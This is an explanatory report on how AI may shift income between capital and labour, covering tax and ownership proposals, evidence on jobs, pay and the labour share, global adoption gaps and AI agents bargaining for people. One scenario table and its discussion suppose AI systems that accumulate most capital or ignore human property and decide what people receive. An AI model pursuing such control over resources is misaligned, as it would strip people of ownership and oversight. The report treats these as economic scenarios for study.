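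Income would then go to whoever owns the capital. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient for income before redistribution at 0.42. If every kind of wealth became equally productive and wages stopped mattering, it would rise to about 0.75, the figure for wealth. They expect it to go higher because the poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. A modest house wouldn't earn more when factories automate, but company shares probably would. In 2023 the wealthiest 1% of households owned 54% of publicly traded shares and the bottom half owned 1%. The Gini coefficient for share ownership would be about 0.9 even if ownership were equal within each wealth group.

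Trammell and Patel suggest that if everyone then saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no losses, income inequality might settle at a Gini coefficient of 0.95. This number is an illustration, not a forecast. They put the highest recorded for any country at 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Inequality would keep rising if the rich saved more or earned higher returns. Suppose two families start with equal wealth. One earns 10% a year and reinvests all of it, while the other earns 8% and spends half of that return. After 50 years, the first family is more than 16 times as rich. In today's economy, wages help people without capital build savings, and returns fall as capital accumulates. Both limits on inequality disappear under full automation.

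Returns might differ partly because some investors can buy assets that others can't. Young companies often grow most before they sell shares to the public, and until then only founders, employees and large investors can buy in. Trammell and Patel report that private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. They attribute the rise mainly to intangible assets such as unpublished technology, which small investors can't easily value. AI could make access more unequal by creating more such assets, or less unequal by helping outsiders value companies and pool small savings. Small investors already have some indirect access, for example by owning shares in Microsoft, which has a stake in OpenAI.

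New companies currently help break up old fortunes, since a founder who starts with little can become very rich. Trammell and Patel expect this to end when AI systems are the entrepreneurs, because existing owners of capital can buy those systems and leave them to their heirs.

The argument's two parts rest on different assumptions. Capital's rising share of income depends on machines replacing workers easily and on capital continuing to accumulate. The widening gap among owners depends on some of them persistently saving more or earning higher returns than others. If everyone held the same index fund and saved at the same rate, capital could take all the income without a gap opening among owners.

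### Does the workers' share have to disappear?

The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that Trammell and Patel go too quickly from a rising capital share to one of 100%. Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will make it easier to substitute capital for labor and that capital's share will rise, but says it could stop at 60% or 70%.

Albrecht argues that workers' share of income could approach zero in only two ways. Machines could become perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task in which people have a comparative advantage. Or capital could keep growing without limit relative to the workforce. The second route requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1, and a return on capital that stays high enough to reward further saving however much capital already exists.

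The second condition is hard to meet. In one example, the elasticity is 2 and machines at first earn 12% of their price a year. Savers require 8%, of which 5% covers depreciation and 3% compensates them for waiting to spend their money. The return falls as capital accumulates, and it reaches 8% once capital per worker has quadrupled. Investment then only replaces worn-out machines. Capital's share of income levels off at 50%, up from 33%, and wages are a third higher than at the start. The return in this example can never fall below 4%, so accumulation would continue forever if savers required less than 4%.

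Albrecht thinks AI will raise the return that savers require. An AI chip loses value mainly because next year's chip is better, and Albrecht considers a loss of 30% a year plausible. At that rate, with another 3% to compensate savers for waiting, the chip has to earn 33% a year. Progress in AI therefore pushes capital's share of income up by letting machines replace workers, and down by making existing machines obsolete.

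This limit is weaker than it looks, because a chip becomes obsolete when its successor does more work for the same money. In the two-input model in *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), the ratio of AI capital's income to labour income is proportional to the wage divided by the rental price of AI capital, raised to the power s − 1, where s is the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs. The rental price already covers depreciation. If s is 2 and the rental price of a given amount of machine work falls tenfold relative to wages, a capital share of 33% rises to 83%. Fast obsolescence slows the fall in rental prices but need not stop it while new chips keep improving.

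Albrecht is therefore right that easy substitution alone doesn't eliminate workers' share. But whether capital receives 83% or 100% of income may matter little to people who own no capital, unless total income has grown enough to raise their wages. The next section covers the evidence on wages so far.

### Which input stays scarce?

Trammell, Patel and Albrecht mostly treat capital as one thing. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) divides the inputs to production into physical capital, human thinking and AI software. Physical capital, which includes chips and robots as well as ordinary buildings and equipment, needs instructions from people or software. Over time, most of the income goes to whichever essential input grows most slowly.

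Their five scenarios differ mainly in whether software can replace human thinking and who controls the machines.

| Scenario | Assumption | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | Software always needs human thinking | People and physical capital share the income |
| Partial automation | Some essential tasks still need people | The same, after a longer rise in inequality |
| Transformative AI | Software can do every essential task | Owners of physical capital receive nearly all the income |
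| Dual economy | AI systems control their own income but respect human property | AI systems gradually acquire most of the capital |
| AI-run economy | AI systems ignore human property | AI systems decide what people receive |

If AI automates only some tasks, workers move into the tasks that software can't do. Those tasks then limit how much the economy can produce, so people who can do them earn more. A hospital with instant, free diagnosis still has to pay its nurses if patients need human care. So automating 90% of tasks could have almost the opposite effect on labour's share of income from automating all of them.

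In the third scenario, software companies lose out as well as workers. Once software is good enough and easy to copy, its share of income also approaches zero, and the income goes to the owners of chips and robots, which are now the bottleneck. This already partly describes the AI industry, where competitors can copy a model in months but not a chip factory. However, Growiec and colleagues assume that each input's income roughly matches its contribution to output. A software company that could shut out rivals might keep a large share for much longer. They also assume that ownership of each input stays as concentrated as it is now, so their model leaves out the widening gap between rich families that Trammell and Patel predict.

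The last two scenarios drop the assumption that people own the capital. The blogger thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, considers that assumption the central weakness of Trammell and Patel's essay. Their conclusion follows easily, thezvi writes, if people remain the main owners, property rights survive and governments can still collect taxes. But if AI systems are allowed to own property and invest better than people do, they end up with the capital. Growiec and colleagues write that inequality among people might then fall, because the human economy would be a small and shrinking part of the total economy.

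### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel think a steep, progressive and global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop extreme inequality under full automation. Albrecht replies that such a tax would hurt workers as long as the economy still needs them.

In the earlier example, suppose the government takes half of what owners earn after depreciation. Savers who want 3% after tax now need 6% before it, plus 5% for depreciation, so investment stops when the return has fallen to 11% instead of 8%. The economy ends up with about a third as much capital as it would without the tax. Wages end up 5% above their starting level instead of 33%. If the government gives all the revenue to workers, their total income is 21% above the starting level, still less than it would be without the tax.

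This result depends on savers refusing to accept less than 3%. If rich people would keep saving anyway, because they already have more than they want to spend, the tax falls mainly on them. Trammell and Patel favour taxing large inheritances for a similar reason. They cite an estimate that around half of what people leave to their heirs is money they had expected to need themselves, so taxing inheritances should reduce saving by less than other capital taxes do.

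Albrecht's objection also weakens as machines become closer substitutes for people. If they were perfect substitutes, wages wouldn't depend on the number of machines, so a tax that reduced that number couldn't lower wages. The tax would still slow growth, and Trammell and Patel accept that it would do so more than it would today, because capital would be driving all the growth. But people without capital would need an income from somewhere, and as thezvi points out, a very small tax could support a great deal of consumption in an economy that rich.

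Governments would also have to stop capital from moving abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after around a decade if returns were 5% a year, and in less than a year if they were 100%. An international agreement would remove the reason to move capital, but Albrecht notes that people could still respond to the tax by saving less.

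A tax on consumption avoids part of this problem, since a constant rate doesn't penalise people for saving now and spending later. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) find that such a tax could become a main source of revenue once AI displaces workers. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), they add that governments should distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that firms use in production. Taxing the chips in a factory discourages investment, but a tax on a household's AI companion raises money without making factories less productive.

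However, a consumption tax does little to spread ownership. A family that earns $1 billion a year and spends $10 million pays tax only on the $10 million and adds the other $990 million to its wealth. That may be acceptable if the aim is to give everyone a good standard of living, but much less so if the worry is that wealth brings power. A consumption tax also raises little if AI systems absorb most resources for their own purposes. For that case, Korinek and Lockwood model taxing autonomous AI as a harvesting problem, in which a government decides how much to take now and how much to leave growing.

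Taxes on land and on the tokens that AI models process are narrower and have more obvious limits. Land can't move abroad, but Trammell and Patel estimate that land and other natural resources, excluding the value of urban locations, earn no more than about 5% of total income. A token tax could reduce inequality in the short run, but in the model of Growiec and colleagues it eventually raises almost nothing because software's share of income disappears. It could remain useful for longer if a few developers kept their market power.

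### Sharing ownership or paying cash

A government could give everyone some capital instead of taxing capital income every year. Noema's *Here’s How To Share AI’s Future Wealth* calls this predistribution, which means preventing inequality by giving people equal access to the assets that produce income. In one version, large companies must transfer some of their shares to a public fund that pays every citizen the same dividend.

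Broad ownership makes sense under more of the scenarios than most other proposals do. People would receive a modest dividend and still live mainly on wages if AI is an ordinary technology, and their dividends would grow if capital takes most of the income. Broad ownership is also the only proposal in the survey by Growiec and colleagues that makes ownership less concentrated. They add that people must not be able to sell their stakes. Otherwise, those short of money would sell to the rich, and ownership would become concentrated again.

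Acquiring the shares is the difficult part. A government would probably need taxes to buy them. If it instead forces companies to hand over 20% of their shares, and investors expect it to do so again, investors will treat the policy as a tax on future profits. Albrecht's argument about lower investment and wages then applies to broad ownership too. A single transfer would do less damage if investors believed it would never be repeated, but governments would struggle to convince them of that.

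A simpler option is a universal basic income, which gives everyone the same regular cash payment with no conditions. Growiec and colleagues report that trials have generally found improvements in well-being and little reduction in work, although no country has adopted a permanent programme. The trials took place in economies where most people could still earn wages, so they are better evidence about partial automation than about a world without paid work.

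Whether a basic income reduces inequality for long depends on how the government funds it and how fast the payments grow. Wage taxes become unable to fund it as wages shrink relative to the economy. A fixed payment that starts at 20% of average income falls to 2% if the economy grows tenfold. Growiec and colleagues therefore suggest linking the payment to capital income and funding it with capital taxes. After tax, this could distribute income in much the same way as shared ownership. But a small group would still own the machines, and it would have a reason and the money to lobby for smaller payments.

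## What has AI done to jobs, pay and profits so far?

In the economic models of the last section, wages depend on whether AI replaces workers or makes them more productive. The clearest evidence comes from single workplaces, where AI has mostly made people more productive and helped the weakest workers most. AI's effects are much harder to find in the figures for whole occupations or countries.

### Experiments within a single job

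*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents for a large software company. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't have it yet. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30% more, while the best agents gained little speed and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

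This is likely because the model had learned from the conversations of good agents and passed their methods on to the others. The agents retained some of this knowledge. During software outages, when the assistant offered no suggestions, they still worked faster than before they first used it. The best agents had supplied much of the knowledge and gained little in return, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether companies should pay workers for the data that trains such systems.

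*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by Noy and Zhang, reports the writing experiment that Barr cited. In early 2023, they gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks from their own line of work, such as a press release or a delicate email. They offered ChatGPT to a randomly chosen half for the second task. Experienced professionals graded the texts without knowing who had used ChatGPT. It cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%. In the comparison group, people who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.41 between the two grades (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In the ChatGPT group, the correlation was 0.14.

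However, most people in the ChatGPT group added little to their second text. A third said they had submitted ChatGPT's answer unedited, and most of those who made changes spent no more than two minutes on them. Their grades were no higher than those for ChatGPT's unedited output. The gap between strong and weak writers shrank largely because both were now submitting ChatGPT's writing. An employer who noticed this might pay the weaker writer more, or might employ neither. Noy and Zhang also chose tasks that needed no precise facts or knowledge of a particular company, and they expect smaller gains in real jobs.

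Gaps can also narrow because the best workers get worse. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial among agents who answer customers' messages about orders at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. An AI assistant diagnosed each problem and proposed a solution. On average, agents who used it finished chats sooner and got better ratings, but customers were about as likely as before to return with the same problem within three days. The weakest agents improved most, while the top fifth got lower ratings and had more customers come back. These agents handle several chats at once, and using the assistant led them to keep each customer waiting longer, so it may have disrupted a routine that already worked.

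### From one job to the whole economy

AI can narrow the pay gap between people in the same job while widening the gap between rich and poor. GovAI's *AI’s Impact on Income Inequality in the US* warns that the first gains in productivity could go mainly to people in well-paid occupations. Suppose an office has two analysts, who earn $120,000 and $80,000, and four cleaners, who earn $30,000 each. AI makes the higher-paid analyst 10% more productive and the other 30% more productive, and their pay rises to match. The pay gap between the analysts falls from 50% to 27%. But the cleaners' pay doesn't change, so inequality across the office, measured by the Gini coefficient, rises by about a tenth.

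Barr pointed out that the cleaners, whose jobs AI can't do, have an advantage if AI mostly replaces people but a disadvantage if it mostly helps them. Barr's optimistic scenario resembles the history of the spreadsheet, which took over the simplest parts of accounting and made accountants more productive. AI would give people tutoring and expert help they couldn't previously afford, and new occupations would appear. In the pessimistic scenario, AI replaces some lower- and middle-income workers, as well as young graduates, whose skills it can copy more easily than earlier technologies could.

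The effect of higher productivity on employment also depends on demand. If each support agent resolves 15% more problems and customers have no more problems than before, the company needs 13% fewer agents. If customers ask for 15% more help because it has become quicker and cheaper, the company needs as many agents as before. Noy and Zhang suggest that people might want far more software if programming became cheap, but perhaps not far more advertising.

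### Young workers in exposed jobs

Economists call a job exposed to AI if a language model could do many of its tasks or speed them up. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) divided occupations into five groups by exposure and tracked them in records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by 4% even in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of mass job losses.

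Employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is now 19% below where it would be had it also grown by 10%. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap. Employers hired fewer young people for exposed jobs but didn't dismiss more of them.

The researchers also used data on what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but did not fall in the same way where users mostly ask for help with work they do themselves. This is the study's best evidence that AI is responsible, since there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would produce such a pattern.

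Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) of Anthropic, in *Labor Market Impacts of AI*, found a weaker version of the decline in a US government household survey. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in highly exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, though this was barely statistically significant. They found no similar fall among older workers and no clear rise in unemployment in exposed occupations. But their method could detect only differences of about one percentage point or more in the unemployment rate, and young people who return to university or stop looking for work don't count as unemployed.

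### Rival explanations

Hiring of young people could also have fallen because the US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, or because many companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. The table shows how far young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth from November 2022 to June 2026, before and after Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the jobs. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals calculated from their standard errors.

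| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from data before 2020, when rate changes mainly affected industries that make goods, so it may understate how much the 2022 increases hurt office work.

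Adjusting for education makes the largest difference, and that difference is hard to interpret. The pandemic may have left graduates less well prepared, in which case the adjustment rightly removes something unrelated to AI. But if AI is best at replacing knowledge that people learn from textbooks, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Among occupations with few graduates, young people still did worse in the jobs more exposed to AI, so poorly prepared graduates can't be the whole explanation.

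The pandemic hiring boom explains some of the decline but probably not most of it. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI had risen 13 points relative to the least exposed, compared with 2018 and 2019. It has since fallen 30 points, 17 more than it had gained. If companies still needed fewer new juniors because they hired too many in 2021, exposed occupations should now have unusually many workers in their late twenties. Instead, the estimate for ages 26 to 30 is about 5 points below the least exposed jobs, although the range includes zero.

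A more serious problem is that the gap is much smaller in nationally representative data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey (range −5.5 to +1.1). ADP's customers are larger than the average US firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revised survey weights, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their update. They call their results early indicators that don't establish cause. Hiring of young people into exposed jobs has probably slowed at large firms, but the 19% figure is a poor guide to how many jobs AI has removed nationally.

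### Workplaces that adopted AI and workplaces that didn't

If AI is causing the decline, it should be steepest at the firms that use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested this in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 people in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, journalists and office clerks, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

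Two years after the release, chatbots had made no measurable difference to users' earnings or hours. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%, and results were similar for daily users. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the AI explanation.

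The chatbots had still changed how people worked. Among people whose employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied the chatbots and trained staff to use them, 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users (85%) spent the saved time on other tasks. Some used chatbots to move into new occupations, and their earnings grew faster, but they were too few to affect average earnings.

Two explanations could reconcile the Danish results with a real AI effect. The records end in December 2024, before AI agents could reliably complete long tasks without help, so the effect may have come later. AI could also reduce hiring at firms that don't use it, for example if they expect to need fewer juniors soon or lose customers to a competitor that has adopted it. A comparison between adopters and non-adopters would miss that reduction.

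### Pay

Researchers disagree about whether AI has slowed wage growth. *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a study of 321 US occupations by the investment firm Apollo. After 2023, real wages grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly in occupations where people used Claude most than in those where they used it least, while employment didn't change significantly. The slowdown was 10.7 points in the lowest-paid quarter and not significant in the highest-paid quarter. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the reverse, with employment falling among the young and little difference in base pay.

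The Apollo result deserves less weight because only 11 occupations counted as highly exposed, so a few unusual ones could have produced it. The payroll study is limited too, because it leaves out bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in many exposed jobs. Lichtenberg also describes IESE Business School research on 138 million workers, which found that starting pay fell most for junior roles at exposed firms. Hiring and pay may therefore have weakened for people at the start of their careers, but nobody has yet shown how much AI contributed.

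The main results of the payroll study depend on how well exposure scores match people's actual use of AI. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that such scores explain only about half of the variation in AI use between occupations. For example, the scores predicted that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 17% did. Privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes made them cautious.

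### The falling labour share

In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labour share at 53.0% in the same quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Its measure covers nonfarm businesses and includes an estimate of self-employed people's earnings from their work.

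These records do not by themselves show that AI has had an effect. The bureau's measure fell from 63.9% in early 2000, as Popular Information notes, to an average of 55.6% in the 2020s up to the third quarter of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Most of the decline therefore came before companies were using much generative AI. GDN Online lists weaker trade unions and globalisation among the causes.

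The labour share can also fall without any change in technology:

labour share = hourly pay ÷ (output per hour × price)

When companies raise prices without raising wages, a smaller share of their revenue goes to workers. This seems to have happened in the US in the second quarter of 2026. Lichtenberg reports a Morgan Stanley analysis in which non-financial companies' profits rose by $400.9 billion, to 15.2% of the value they added, close to a postwar high. The companies had raised prices while their costs per unit barely changed. Lichtenberg writes that they used AI as cover for the increases, but Morgan Stanley's figures don't show the motive. Hourly pay fell by 0.1% after inflation over the year to that quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

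The shortfall in jobs for young people is too small to explain much of the decline in the labour share. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them worked in exposed occupations. Even if AI caused the whole 19% shortfall and none of those people found other work, about 1% of jobs would be lost. That would lower the labour share by about half a percentage point, or less because young people earn less than average.

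AI may be reducing the labour share in other ways. S&P Global (2026) calls technological change, particularly AI, a leading contributor to the decline since the pandemic, and quotes economists who think AI has let firms hire less and has directed money towards data centres. Part of the effect could come from depreciation. Gross domestic income includes depreciation, so a data centre that earns just enough to replace its chips adds to the owners' share without making a profit.

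If AI were already letting companies produce much more with fewer people, output per hour should be rising quickly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts its growth at 2.2% a year since late 2019, a period that began three years before ChatGPT. Annual growth was 2.9% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, but 2.1% in the third quarter, according to the bureau's November release. Some of the recent growth may also be unrelated to AI. For example, a company that hired too many people in 2022 can raise output per hour once its sales grow enough to keep them busy.

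### AI investors and the firms that use AI

Many companies have adopted AI without yet seeing much benefit. Humlum and Vestergaard cite research by Yotzov and colleagues (2026) in which firms widely used generative AI but saw little effect on employment or productivity. In Denmark, most employers in the exposed occupations had introduced chatbots in some form by late 2024. At the workplaces that did most to promote them, 93% of workers had used a chatbot at work, but only 28% used one daily. These companies' spending on AI is income for the businesses that sell chips, computing and models, so the sellers can prosper for years before their customers do.

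People who owned shares in the sellers gained much more, at least until the autumn. US household wealth rose by about $21 trillion between early 2024 and early 2026, and directly held shares accounted for half of the increase, according to the Morgan Stanley research that Lichtenberg describes. The bank expected AI-related companies to provide nearly 40% of profit growth in the S&P 500 index of large companies in 2026 and 2027. The top fifth of earners hold 87% of directly owned shares and mutual funds. Their holdings were worth $49.8 trillion, six times their annual earnings from work. The bottom two-fifths held shares worth about one year's earnings.

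These gains came mostly from higher share prices, which depend on what investors expect companies to earn, so they could disappear before AI had changed anyone's job. Some disappeared when AI shares fell in autumn 2026. A 10% fall in the value of the top fifth's holdings would cost them about $5 trillion and make wealth more equal without raising anyone's wages.

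## Do people and countries with better AI pull further ahead?

Barr warned that workers with the most advanced and expensive models might outcompete workers with basic ones, and that firms with poor access to AI could fall steadily further behind. People can be at a disadvantage in four ways. A farmer without electricity can't use AI at all. A shopkeeper with a phone may have only a weak model, or one that is poor at the local language. Another shopkeeper may have an excellent model but follow its bad suggestions as well as its good ones. A third may recognise good advice but lack the money, staff or power supply to act on it. Cheaper models help with access and quality, but they do much less to give people the skill to judge AI's advice or the resources to act on it.

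### Who uses AI

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. The table compares the Global North (broadly, the rich countries) with the Global South. The 2025 figures come from Microsoft (2026), those for the first quarter of 2026 from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), and the latest from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

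| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

Microsoft calls this a widening divide and says adoption grew nearly twice as fast in the North during 2025. That is true in percentage points, but relative to its starting level, use grew by about 8% in both groups. The ratio between them has hardly changed since, so the South is neither catching up nor falling further behind in proportional terms.

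These numbers are rough. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from anonymised data on the use of Microsoft's own products in 147 economies and adjusts for differences in access to devices. Coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

Misra and colleagues found a strong correlation between a country's AI use and its GDP, but there are large exceptions. The United States ranked 21st in AI use in the second quarter of 2026, at 33.0%, about half of Singapore's 64.3%. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reported 70.1% for the United Arab Emirates in the first quarter.

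Lack of access could explain the whole gap between North and South. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people, about half the world, lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity and an internet connection. Microsoft's averages imply that about four-fifths of working-age people live in the South. If nearly everyone without the basics lives there, roughly 40% of people in the South who could use AI already do, compared with 29% of people in the North. This calculation is crude, because working-age people are probably better connected than children and the elderly. But it suggests that providing electricity and internet access would do more to close the gap than persuading people to try AI.

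AI has reached poorer countries unusually quickly. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* puts the delay in reaching them at about 80 years for the steam engine, 40 for electricity and 20 for the internet. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, although they have far more than half of the world's people.

Within rich countries, the clearest divide is by education. In the Federal Reserve's latest household survey, 43% of American workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with a high school degree or less. Nearly all of these people could presumably open a free chatbot, but many of those who hadn't used AI may do work that a chatbot can't help with much, such as cleaning or construction. The survey therefore doesn't show how many are missing out on something useful.

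### Language and model quality

The same model can be excellent in one language and mediocre in another. English accounts for nearly half of web addresses, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, and for a disproportionate share of high-quality training text. Other rich countries' languages also have large datasets, but most languages spoken mainly in poorer countries don't. Microsoft found lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, even after adjusting for GDP and internet access.

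This gap can close quickly when developers work on it. Microsoft partly attributes faster adoption in Asia in early 2026 to models that had become better at Asian languages. South Korea's adoption rate then rose from 37.1% to 40.6% in a single quarter. But South Korea is a rich country with plenty of written Korean to train on. Developers have less text to train on and less money to make when a language is spoken by a few million poor farmers.

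### When good advice widens the gap

In customer support, AI helped the weakest workers most. A trial among small business owners in Kenya had nearly the opposite result. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 owners of businesses such as food stalls, farms and car washes. They gave a randomly chosen half access to a GPT-4 business adviser, which the owners could question over WhatsApp between May and November 2023. Four in five owners had never used generative AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

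The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. But businesses that had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the AI adviser, while businesses that had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The gain for strong businesses is less certain than the difference between the two groups. If a weak business earned $100 a week and a strong one $200, changes of that size would mean the strong business earned about 2.6 times as much as the weak one, up from twice as much.

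Strong and weak owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the difference seems to have come from which suggestions they followed. Suppose the adviser tells a car wash owner to cut prices, advertise and buy a water tank. If the business loses a day's trade every week because the taps run dry, the tank pays for itself, while lower prices only reduce the takings on the other days. An owner has to know the business well to choose the right suggestion. A support agent has an easier task, because the assistant suggests a reply to one problem and the customer's response soon shows whether it worked.

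Tutoring trials have had more encouraging results, though some of them also helped strong students most. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) tested six weeks of after-school English lessons in Nigeria, in which secondary school students used Microsoft's Copilot under a teacher's guidance. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Students of all abilities gained, but girls and those who started with better marks gained most. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the improvement may have come from the added teaching time.

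In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) gave the AI to tutors rather than to the children they taught. Their trial covered 900 tutors and 1,800 American schoolchildren from underserved communities. During sessions, the system suggested what the tutor could say next, such as a guiding question. Children whose tutors had it were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for children with lower-rated tutors.

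Weak performers therefore seem to do best when someone else has already narrowed their choices, as a teacher does with a lesson plan. The World Bank reports that most of the visible gains in public services in developing countries come from predictive AI, such as weather forecasts that help farmers manage their crops. Farmers can act on a forecast without knowing how to question a chatbot. The World Bank also promotes "small AI", meaning cheap tools for specific tasks, some of which work by text or voice call on basic phones.

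The Kenyan result is also three years old. A current model might start with a question about the water supply, which would leave less to the owner's judgement. The owner would still need the money for a tank.

### Bargaining through unequal agents

AI agents can act for their users as well as advise them. If a buyer and a seller both leave the bargaining to AI, the one with the better agent may get the better price.

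*Project Deal* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested this on 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals for them with no further human involvement. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone was represented by Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees then exchanged real goods and money based on the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets.

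For the same item, Opus, the better agent, got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Those differences were 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. In one case, the two models sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer, Opus for $65 and Haiku for $38.

The employees with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. A worse deal is hard to spot when nobody knows the correct price of an item, such as a used snowboard, though people might be more alert when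 selling a house.

Weaker agents also lost money in simulations with older models. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and property. A weak model selling to a strong one received 9.5% less on average than a strong seller would have, while a weak buyer paid only about 2% more. Consumers are usually buyers, so the 2% figure is more relevant to them, though it still amounts to $600 on a $30,000 car. Weak agents also made plain mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its user's budget in 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. But a large budget was itself a disadvantage, because agents with more to spend bargained less hard.

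A more capable model doesn't always negotiate a better deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost one side money in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest never did. Within OpenAI's range, the stronger model got a larger share of the gains. Between companies, however, capability poorly predicted which model got the larger share. Alibaba's best model kept only 27% of the gains when selling to other companies' best models, while Google's kept 48%.

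Instructions about how patient each agent should be had the largest influence on the split, and any user can change those for free. In Anthropic's market, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. A rich buyer can therefore buy a more reliable agent but not a guaranteed advantage, at least until someone works out which models and instructions get the best deals and sells that knowledge.

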